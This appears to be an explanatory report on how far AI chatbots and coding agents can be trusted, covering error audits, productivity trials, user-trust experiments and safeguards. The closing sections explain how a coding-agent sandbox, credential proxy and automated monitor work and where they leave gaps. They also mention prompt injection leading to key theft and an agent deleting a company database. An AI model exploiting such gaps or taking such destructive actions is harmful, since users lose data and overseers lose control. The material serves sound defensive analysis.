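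The same caution applies to the financial test. Of the failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline and 37.1% were incomplete in some other way, so at least 55% were omissions. Invented rules caused 6.1% of the failures, which is about 3.5% of all answers. Excluding omissions lowers the failure rate from 57% to roughly 25%. Someone who wants a general idea of how pensions are taxed may not mind the omissions, but someone who misses a deadline because a chatbot left it out would be right to call the answer wrong.

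Saturn's all-or-nothing rule also makes long answers fail more often than short ones, much as one bad part can make a whole project fail in the Remote Labor Index.

Some health audits score answers only with questionnaires developed for patient leaflets, which check things like whether the text explains the treatment options but don't measure accuracy. In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that differences in such scores don't establish that one chatbot is more accurate than another.

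### Hard questions, free versions and old models

The BMJ Open researchers wrote questions that would "strain" the chatbots towards misinformation, a common way to test for weaknesses. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are, since real questions are not always adversarial. Their 50% figure is a fair warning for people who ask a chatbot about a health myth they half believe, but a poor estimate of how often it gives a problematic answer to a plain question such as how a vaccine works.

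Models fail more often on harder questions, even when nobody is trying to trick them. They failed 46% of the time on Saturn's easiest questions, which covered general financial literacy, and 88% of the time on hard ones, which combined several tax rules and exact figures. The overall failure rate of 57% is an average, so it depends on how many questions of each difficulty Saturn included.

The version matters too. Free models failed 63% of Saturn's questions and paid ones 49%. The best model, the paid Claude Opus 5, failed 39%, while the worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82%. Two people who both asked Claude about their pensions could therefore have had very different experiences, and the headline figure would probably be wrong for both.

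Audits also tend to be out of date by the time they appear, because grading by hand and publishing take a long time. BMJ Group announced the health results in April 2026, fourteen months after the researchers had collected the answers. ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before the EBU and BBC published their results. People still cite the figures long afterwards. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that when the EBU called for stricter rules on AI and news in July 2026, the evidence on assistants' errors was still the 45% from answers written more than a year earlier. Old audits remain useful for the kinds of error they document, but their percentages shouldn't guide a decision about a current model.

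Few of these audits compare chatbots with people, although the practical alternative to a chatbot is often a busy professional or a web search. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared chatbots with human experts on questions that patients ask about weight-loss surgery. Graders marked 17% of the experts' answers and 5% of the chatbots' as incorrect, and about 10% of the experts' and 3% of the chatbots' as potentially harmful or misleading. Answers that lacked key information counted as incorrect, which may have favoured chatbots, since they tend to write at length. Even so, an error rate of 5% or 20% isn't a reason to avoid a chatbot if the available alternative does worse.

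### Objections and interests

The first version of the study of legal AI tools by Magesh and colleagues tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product to test, because it offers practical guidance and lawyers don't use it to research case law. The researchers replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool and the company had refused. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

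Thomson Reuters also said that its own tests, on the kinds of question its customers ask, had found about 90% accuracy. This figure and the study's could both be right, because the researchers deliberately included questions with false premises and questions about recent changes in the law, which may be rare among a law firm's daily searches. To judge which figure is closer to their own experience, a lawyer would have to compare their questions with both sets.

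The EBU and BBC anticipated similar objections. They used free versions because most people do, and plain questions because there is little evidence that the public uses more elaborate prompts. They didn't consider difficulty when they chose the questions. They also temporarily removed the technical blocks that many broadcasters use to keep AI assistants off their websites. Those blocks would be in place in ordinary use, so in this respect the test favored the assistants.

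The auditors may also have something to gain from poor results. Broadcasters fear that assistants will take their audiences, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the audit, is suing OpenAI over copyright. The journalists were partly judging how the assistants had used their own employers' work, and a journalist may well regard a missing link as more serious than a reader would. Saturn sells AI to financial advisers, who benefit if the public thinks that free chatbots give bad advice. None of this shows that the figures are wrong. The EBU and BBC hid the assistants' names from the graders and published their definitions, counts and many of the answers, so a sceptic can check much of their work. Saturn's result deserves less confidence until someone outside the company has graded a sample of the same answers.

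### Which errors recur, and where sources help

The audits found several of the same kinds of error. Both the news assistants and the legal tools cited sources that didn't support the claims attached to them, which journalists at Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, called "ceremonial citations". Some answers gave out-of-date facts, especially about who holds an office or what a rule now says. Others left out necessary qualifications. When Gemini described a new British law on disposable vapes, it wrote that buying them would be illegal, although the law banned only their sale and supply. Perplexity told Czech Radio that the law prohibits surrogacy in Czechia, but the law neither forbids nor permits it.

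Access to sources clearly reduces errors. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested answered 89% to 97% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with web search on, and 51% to 61% with it off. Such a drop is to be expected for events that happened after the models' training ended. In law, the tools with a database hallucinated less than GPT-4, but the worst still did so in a third of its answers.

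Search also changes what causes the remaining errors. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of cases the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it found a source on the same topic that gave different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right source. The chatbots did worst in Hindi, with 79% accuracy against 89% to 91% in the other languages, apparently because their searches often led them to English pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot had to say what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English industry website that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

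That answer may not be false, since two sources can count sailors differently, but it was wrong about what the article reported. When a chatbot has searched the web, the most useful check is often to open the link and see whether the page is about the right place, period and group of people, because the chatbot has probably copied the number correctly.

Search helps much less when the question contains a mistake. For four days, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of their American questions, such as who had said something. Four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on the correct versions, but between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. Chatbots that noticed more of the mistakes did not always answer more questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly. People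 who misremember a story, or who ask a chatbot to confirm something they heard, should therefore expect more errors than the scores on the correct versions suggest. It is safer to ask what happened than to ask a question that assumes a particular event took place.

Models from late 2025 still invented references, although a search should in principle eliminate this error. In the rosacea study, the share of references that didn't exist ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so those answers contained no invented ones but also gave readers no sources to check.

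Wrong answers rarely look different from right ones. Saturn found that the chatbots gave both in the same fluent, authoritative tone. Chatbots also rarely declined to answer. They declined only two of 250 questions in the BMJ Open study and 17 of 3,113 in the EBU and BBC audit, including the questions that individual broadcasters had added. How often a chatbot cites sources is not a reliable sign of its accuracy either. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers about the news and came fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 85% and came third.

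A working link doesn't prove that a reference is real. ChatGPT supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier that leads to a paper online, for more than 94% of the references it invented for the Deakin researchers, and 64% of those DOIs led to a real paper on an unrelated subject. A student who clicked the link and saw a journal's website might have been satisfied, though comparing the paper's title with the citation would have revealed the mistake in a few seconds.

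Readers have no such shortcut for news answers. To check one properly, they have to open every source, check each claim and quotation against it, and know enough about the story to notice what is missing. Journalists who did this as part of their job for the EBU and BBC audit reported that it could take several hours for a single answer.

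## Experiments and surveys on what users believe

Hardly anyone spends hours checking a chatbot's answer, so most people judge an AI system by how well it seems to work for them, and they pass that impression on when asked. Researchers have tested these impressions by timing people who work with and without AI, and by asking people to judge answers the researchers already know to be right or wrong. The impressions were often wrong, even among experts who had just spent many hours with the tools.

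### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

METR, which evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, ran the best-known of these experiments. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who completed 246 tasks with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. They worked on open-source projects with more than a million lines of code each, and had contributed to their project for an average of five years.

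Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the programmers could use any AI tool, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Setting the tasks in advance matters because AI can lead people to write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces, which would raise a count of lines or finished pieces even if nobody got more done.

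The researchers measured the effect of AI as

(average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and adjusted it for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be. The result was 0.19. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have thought that they finished in 80 minutes when they actually needed 119. Experts in economics and in machine learning did worse still, with average predictions of 39% and 38% less time.

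These programmers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they couldn't judge the difference that AI made. One likely reason is that a programmer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster.

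Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code, so the AI's errors took time even when the programmers caught them.

Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The choice of programmers and projects is a more serious limitation. These programmers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues wrote that their result was compatible with large gains on new projects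 or unfamiliar code.

### A follow-up that programmers avoided

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that the returning programmers had needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones an estimated 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

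METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 20 of 100 hours, or 20%. If the programmer withholds two of those four tasks from the trial, the trial would measure a saving of 10 hours out of 80, or 12.5%. If he withholds all four, it would measure no effect. Losing the programmers who benefit most from AI also lowers the estimate, so METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. Although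 a coin flip decided the conditions, people chose which tasks to submit beforehand, which created a selection effect like the one in stories about AI.

The argument assumes that programmers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) checked this assumption against the published data. Overall, AI reduced the time by about 6%. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which programmers had expected to save at least an hour, compared with 5% for the others. Their expectations therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, though TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. TFD also made a deliberately generous guess at the effect of the missing data. Assuming that half of the tasks and programmers were missing, and that AI helped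 them about as much as the best cases in the sample, gave a reduction of about 20%.

The follow-up had other problems. METR had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken.

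Despite all this, the 19% slowdown clearly doesn't describe current tools. It was measured when many programmers still used AI mainly through chat and editor suggestions, with models that are now well over a year old. Agents such as Claude Code became common during 2025, and METR itself believes that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026. Models have kept improving since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

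Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, so people had less reason to refuse. But comparing two models on a single task can't measure how much either helps compared with having no AI. The early trial's finding about belief may hold true for longer than its finding about speed, because people who use AI for everything have even less to compare it with.

### Fast work, valuable work and correct work

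Suppose an agent takes half an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a researcher six hours by hand. The agent made the task 12 times as fast, but the dashboard may add almost no value if the researcher would never have bothered to build it otherwise. If one of its charts is wrong and the researcher doesn't notice, they will still report a twelvefold speedup. So a researcher can truthfully say that AI made them much faster even if their work is hardly more valuable and contains more errors.

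In May 2026, METR published a survey that asked 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about the speed and value of their work separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the first trial, when AI was slowing its 16 programmers down. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the comparison is a reason to be careful with remembered gains.

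Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may well be more enthusiastic about AI than the rest. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had given at least two estimates of tenfold value or more. In the two cases where they could see the finished work, they were confident that the person had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

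Records of actual use avoid some of the problems with memory. A separate METR study used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven staff members in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent, measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another, who typically had more than two agents running at once.

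METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people don't use Claude Code all day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, so they are 2.5 times as fast overall. People also take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a check of eight finished pieces of work by one person, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time. The language model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, and were usually too high. The model also counted a task as a success if the user moved on without complaining, so work with an error the user missed would have counted as time saved.

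Counting code has similar weaknesses. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, considers a report that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. His simplest model treats research output as

(amount of code)^*β* × (amount of other work)^(1 − *β*)

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If *β* is one half and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. AI may also need more lines to do the same job. In the early METR trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true figure for Anthropic is 1.83, the eightfold increase is really a 4.4-fold one, and the model gives about 2.1 times the output. Kwa's own best guess is 2.5, though he warns that it would be too high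 if much of the new code is barely useful.

Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that more code may not lead to many more finished products. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of software work at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents increased the number of lines written by 30%. The number of completed tasks and projects rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The extra code was held up in review, where reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. A programmer who writes code faster may therefore honestly report a large gain while a colleague spends the saved time checking the code.

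| Evidence | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | 19% more time with AI | Newer tools, unfamiliar code |
| Follow-up trial, from August 2025 | 18% and 4% less time | People and tasks that depend most on AI; work with several agents at once |
| Survey, early 2026 | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value | Whether the respondents are right; people who didn't reply |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 times the speed | Work without AI, the value of each task, unnoticed errors |
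| Company records, to March 2026 | 30% more code, little or no more finished work | The value of what firms finished |

None of the figures in this table is an error rate. The timed trials come closest, because a programmer's time includes finding and fixing the AI's mistakes, and most of the code then went to another person for review. But a tool that is right 95% of the time can still slow someone down if its mistakes take a long time to find.

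### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People who ask a chatbot a factual question often have only its answer to go on, whereas programmers can at least run the code it writes. Several experiments have measured how well people can judge such answers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Americans answers from three older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers, most of which included an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also extracted the model's internal confidence, the probability it computed for its own answer, but didn't show it to participants.

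The researchers compared how well the two kinds of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the measure of discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues applied to agents. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' confidence scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing, which scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

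For the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought that the models were right more often than they were. This overestimate depends on the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right as a result. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. Their poor discrimination between right and wrong answers is harder to explain this way, because lowering every estimate by the same amount wouldn't change it.

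In a second experiment, the researchers changed the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' judgements were noticeably more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but most of them didn't know enough about the subject to find a better one.

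People can also do worse with a model's help than the model does alone. In a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any other source. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

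Participants often left out important symptoms, and they couldn't tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. Two participants sent similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models date from 2024, and the participants were acting out an illness they didn't have. Still, the trial shows why a model's score on a medical exam is no substitute for measuring the results patients get.

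The style of an answer also affects trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each asked it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the chatbot more credible when its style was highly conversational.

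The Penn State researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose to click one, and some had no such option. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with the choice did so. This result is hard to interpret because people who choose to check may already be more sceptical. Every answer in the experiment was also false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The researchers would have needed to include some true answers to find out whether the buttons help people tell good answers from bad ones.

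In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw an indicator, such as a label for high or low confidence, a percentage or a list of sources.

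Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and of incorrect ones at 3.63. If the ratings follow bell curves, a person who saw a correct answer would rate it higher than a person who saw an incorrect one only about 55% of the time. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, showing high instead of low confidence raised the rating by about 0.15 points, roughly as much as the answer being correct did. A misleading indicator could therefore have cancelled out participants' slight ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

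Participants were more sceptical about the medical answers than about the other two, which is sensible given the harm an error could do. But they were sceptical of the right dose as well as the wrong one. Once the researchers revealed which answers were correct, trust rose or fell sharply and the confidence indicators no longer made a difference. Trust fell especially far when a wrong answer had been labelled high-confidence.

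One problem with such labels is that people interpret them differently. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users. Some took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Even an accurate percentage could therefore lead some users to check answers less than they should.

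### From one success to the next task

People usually try a system on a few tasks and then decide what else to use it for, rather than judging each answer separately. This works quite well with human experts because their skills tend to go together. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic. A language model's abilities don't follow the same pattern, so its successes can mislead people about what else it can do.

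Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these inferences. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a program could predict many of the changes from the text of the two questions.

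These inferences matter because they determine what people use a model for. Let *h*(*x*) be the share of a person's uses that consist of question *x*, and let *t*(*x*) be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. The person's success rate is then

Σ *h*(*x*) × *t*(*x*)

A benchmark keeps *h* fixed, so a model that gets more questions right always scores higher. In real use, *h* depends on what the person believes about the model, so a model with a higher benchmark score can do worse.

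An example from Vafa and colleagues shows how. One model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user of the first model soon sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so its answers are always right. A user of the second sees it solve a hard calculus problem and concludes that it can do any mathematics. If this user asks equally about all three subjects, the model is wrong a third of the time, although it can do everything the first model can and more. If the two users compared notes, they would conclude that the stronger model was less reliable, which would be true of the way they had used the models.

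The researchers found something similar with actual models. When mistakes mattered little, larger models did better on the questions that people would choose to give them. When mistakes were serious enough that people would use a model only where they felt confident in it, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people too confident. This result comes from a simulation. The researchers predicted what people would believe, and therefore which questions they would give the models, but didn't observe anyone using the models at work. The models, including GPT-4, are also several generations old. Newer ones have fewer gaps, but users who have seen hundreds of good answers may be less prepared for the gaps that remain.

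An earlier experiment measured how such gaps affect professionals' work. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked on 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe. Consultants with AI finished 12% more of these tasks, worked 25% faster and produced results that graders rated more than 40% better. Another group analysed a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

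Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. Consultants in the two groups could therefore have given opposite but accurate reports about GPT-4. The experiment shows that experienced professionals didn't recognise the bad advice they got. It doesn't show that success with the first kind of task leads people to rely too much on AI for the second, because different consultants did each kind. Current models would probably solve that business problem, so the experiment no longer shows where the boundary lies.

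### What people say about their trust

Surveys of trust add up individual users' impressions. Warren and colleagues commissioned a YouGov survey in May 2025 of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the answers they had received at 3.39 for accuracy and 3.14 for trustworthiness. About 81% said they had come across false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, though a third of these people said it had happened only rarely.

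As in the survey by Ryser and colleagues, some of that 19% may have received wrong answers and believed them. YouGov also screened out everyone who used AI less than monthly, so the survey leaves out people who distrust AI so much that they avoid it. A survey of the whole population would probably find less trust, even if the chatbots and their errors were the same.

About 45% of respondents said they were quite or extremely confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, and fewer than 5% had no confidence at all. A month later, the same researchers ran their screenshot experiment on people from the same polling panel, who gave right and wrong answers almost the same ratings. They couldn't look anything up during the experiment. Many might have done better with a search engine, but they would first have had to suspect that something was wrong.

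Nearly 95% of respondents also said that they sometimes checked answers, most often by searching online or looking at the sources. Only 14 of the 1,000 said that they always did, and 39 said that they never did. Records of use can show such habits more precisely. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for a clarification, a check or a revision, and did so more often when a request called for more scientific expertise. Yet 98% of those who answered an accompanying survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

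People can have high hopes for AI and still correct its output often, because the hopes are about what AI will achieve overall and each correction is about one answer. The chat records also don't show when a scientist checks a result in the laboratory or in a textbook. The remaining two thirds of requests therefore include answers that scientists checked elsewhere as well as answers they simply accepted.

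Stated trust shows what people want and where they feel at risk. In the YouGov survey, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, and 77% about legal matters, but only 42% about games and role-playing. Asking similar samples the same question every year would also show whether trust was rising or falling, but not whether it should be, because that depends on how often the systems err at the tasks people give them. The average rating of 3.14 also covers very different tasks. Half of respondents had recently used AI for research or recommendations, 39% for writing or editing and 9% for coding.

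## How safeguards change the trust that is warranted

Someone who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one can still rely on AI for a lot of work if safeguards catch the errors or limit the damage they do. Sandboxes, backups and restricted credentials (passwords or access tokens that permit only a few operations) limit the damage even if nobody notices the mistake. Tests, proof checkers, source checks and human review catch errors, but they don't protect against the ones they miss.

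### The cost of relying on an output

The expected cost of relying on an output is

*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of checking, *p* the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *L* the average loss from an error the check misses. A sandbox reduces *L*. Tests raise *d* but usually raise *c* too. The formula assumes that a detected error costs nothing beyond the check, so it leaves out the cost of redoing the work, which Huang and colleagues include in their model.

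Suppose a coding agent does something destructive once in 10,000 sessions, and the damage comes to $50,000. Without safeguards, the average loss is $5 a session. In a sandbox where the agent can destroy only a copy of the project that costs $100 to restore, the average loss is one cent. The agent is just as likely to make the mistake, so it deserves no more trust, but relying on it is much cheaper. If setting up the sandbox takes $100 worth of someone's time, it pays for itself after about 20 sessions.

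The $5 loss per session is an average. A freelancer who runs 500 sessions a year without safeguards has about a 5% chance of losing $50,000 that year and otherwise loses nothing. About nineteen in twenty such freelancers would truthfully report that the agent had done no harm, and the twentieth might be out of business. A sandbox is therefore worth more than $5 a session to anyone who couldn't afford the loss.

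Defective code needs a different safeguard. Suppose 10% of the functions an agent writes have a defect. Tests that catch 80% of the defects cut the rate to 2%. If a missed defect costs $500 on average, the expected loss per function falls from $50 to $10. The sandbox alone would leave the rate at 10%, because it restricts what the code can reach but doesn't check whether the results are right. The tests wouldn't prevent the destructive action, which happens while the agent is still working.

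The total expected loss is the sum of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* over every way a task can go wrong. Each kind of error needs its own term because a safeguard may work well against one kind and not at all against another.

| Safeguard | What it improves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Lowers the loss | Damage to permitted files, defects in the code |
| Backup out of the agent's reach | Lowers the loss | Leaked data, work done since the last copy |
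| Restricted credential | Lowers the loss | Misuse of the permitted operations |
| Tests | Raises detection | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Proof checker | Raises detection | A formal statement that doesn't say what its author meant |
| Source check | Raises detection | Errors in the source, omissions |
| Human review | Raises detection | Whatever the reviewer can't see or doesn't read |

The effort of checking, *c*, varies as much as the other terms. Opening a link to confirm one date takes seconds, whereas the journalists in the EBU and BBC audit sometimes needed hours to check a whole answer. A reader can keep *c* low by checking only the claims they are going to act on. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension might look up the deadline and skip the history of the scheme.

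### How a coding sandbox works

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one such boundary, the sandbox in Claude Code. When the agent runs a command, the operating system places the same access limits on the command and on any program it starts. A harmless-looking command can launch a script that does something else entirely, but the operating system blocks any access outside the limits, whatever the script is for.

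By default, commands can write only to the project's folder, a folder for temporary files and any other folder the user adds. An attempt to change or delete something elsewhere on the computer fails.

The other limit is on network access. A command inside the sandbox has no direct connection to the internet, so its requests must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes them on only to approved sites. The list of these sites starts empty. When a command needs a site that isn't on the list, the user or an automated check allows or blocks it.

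A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. An agent may read a web page or file in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and then follow them. Without the network limit, it could read a private key and send it to the attacker. Without the file limit, it could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox with full internet access.

Agents often need to log in to other services, but they don't need to hold the password. The version of Claude Code that runs in a web browser keeps the user's git credentials outside the sandbox. The agent's copy of git has a substitute credential with limited powers. When the agent tries to upload code, a proxy verifies the substitute, checks that the upload goes only to the permitted branch of the project, attaches the real credential and forwards the request. Anthropic offers a similar option for people who run Claude Code on their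 own computers. Commands get a placeholder instead of the password, and a proxy inserts the real password only in requests to sites the user has listed.

Sandboxing can save time, whereas most safeguards slow work down. Its limits hold whatever a command does, so the user no longer has to approve each command. In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

### What a sandbox leaves exposed

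Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary". It is off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. It restricts commands, but not Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files or any outside tools the user has connected. Claude may also ask to repeat a failed command outside the sandbox. Stricter settings close some of these gaps, and running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine closes others. Users can test the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in a forbidden folder.

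Even a sandbox without gaps has to give the agent access to what it needs for its work. An agent that can edit a project can also ruin it, so the project needs a backup that the agent can't reach. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including files with passwords. Anthropic points out that any set-up with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. The proxy normally controls where data goes but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so approving a large site where anyone can upload files may let private data leak.

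With these defaults, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database could still have found the access token it used. The network limit would have stopped the deletion only if nobody had approved the hosting company's site.

The protection also ends when code leaves the sandbox. Suppose an agent writes a billing program that charges some customers twice. No one loses money while the program runs in the sandbox, because the customers are invented, but it charges real customers once the company installs it on its own servers. The expected loss from that defect is then the same as if the company had never used a sandbox.

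### People who approve an agent's commands

Many agents ask the user for permission before running a potentially harmful command. This catches errors only if the user reads the request, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of whether people do. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

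Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate didn't change with session length.

If these rates applied to the agent that costs $5 a session, human approval would save 68 cents and the automated check would save $4.45. If a session has 50 prompts and the user spends five seconds on each, approving commands by hand would cost about $7 of the user's time at $100 an hour, or about ten times what it saves.

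Adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just six of the 116 that the check let through. Two safeguards that each catch 80% of errors together catch 96% if they fail independently, but only 80% if they miss the same errors.

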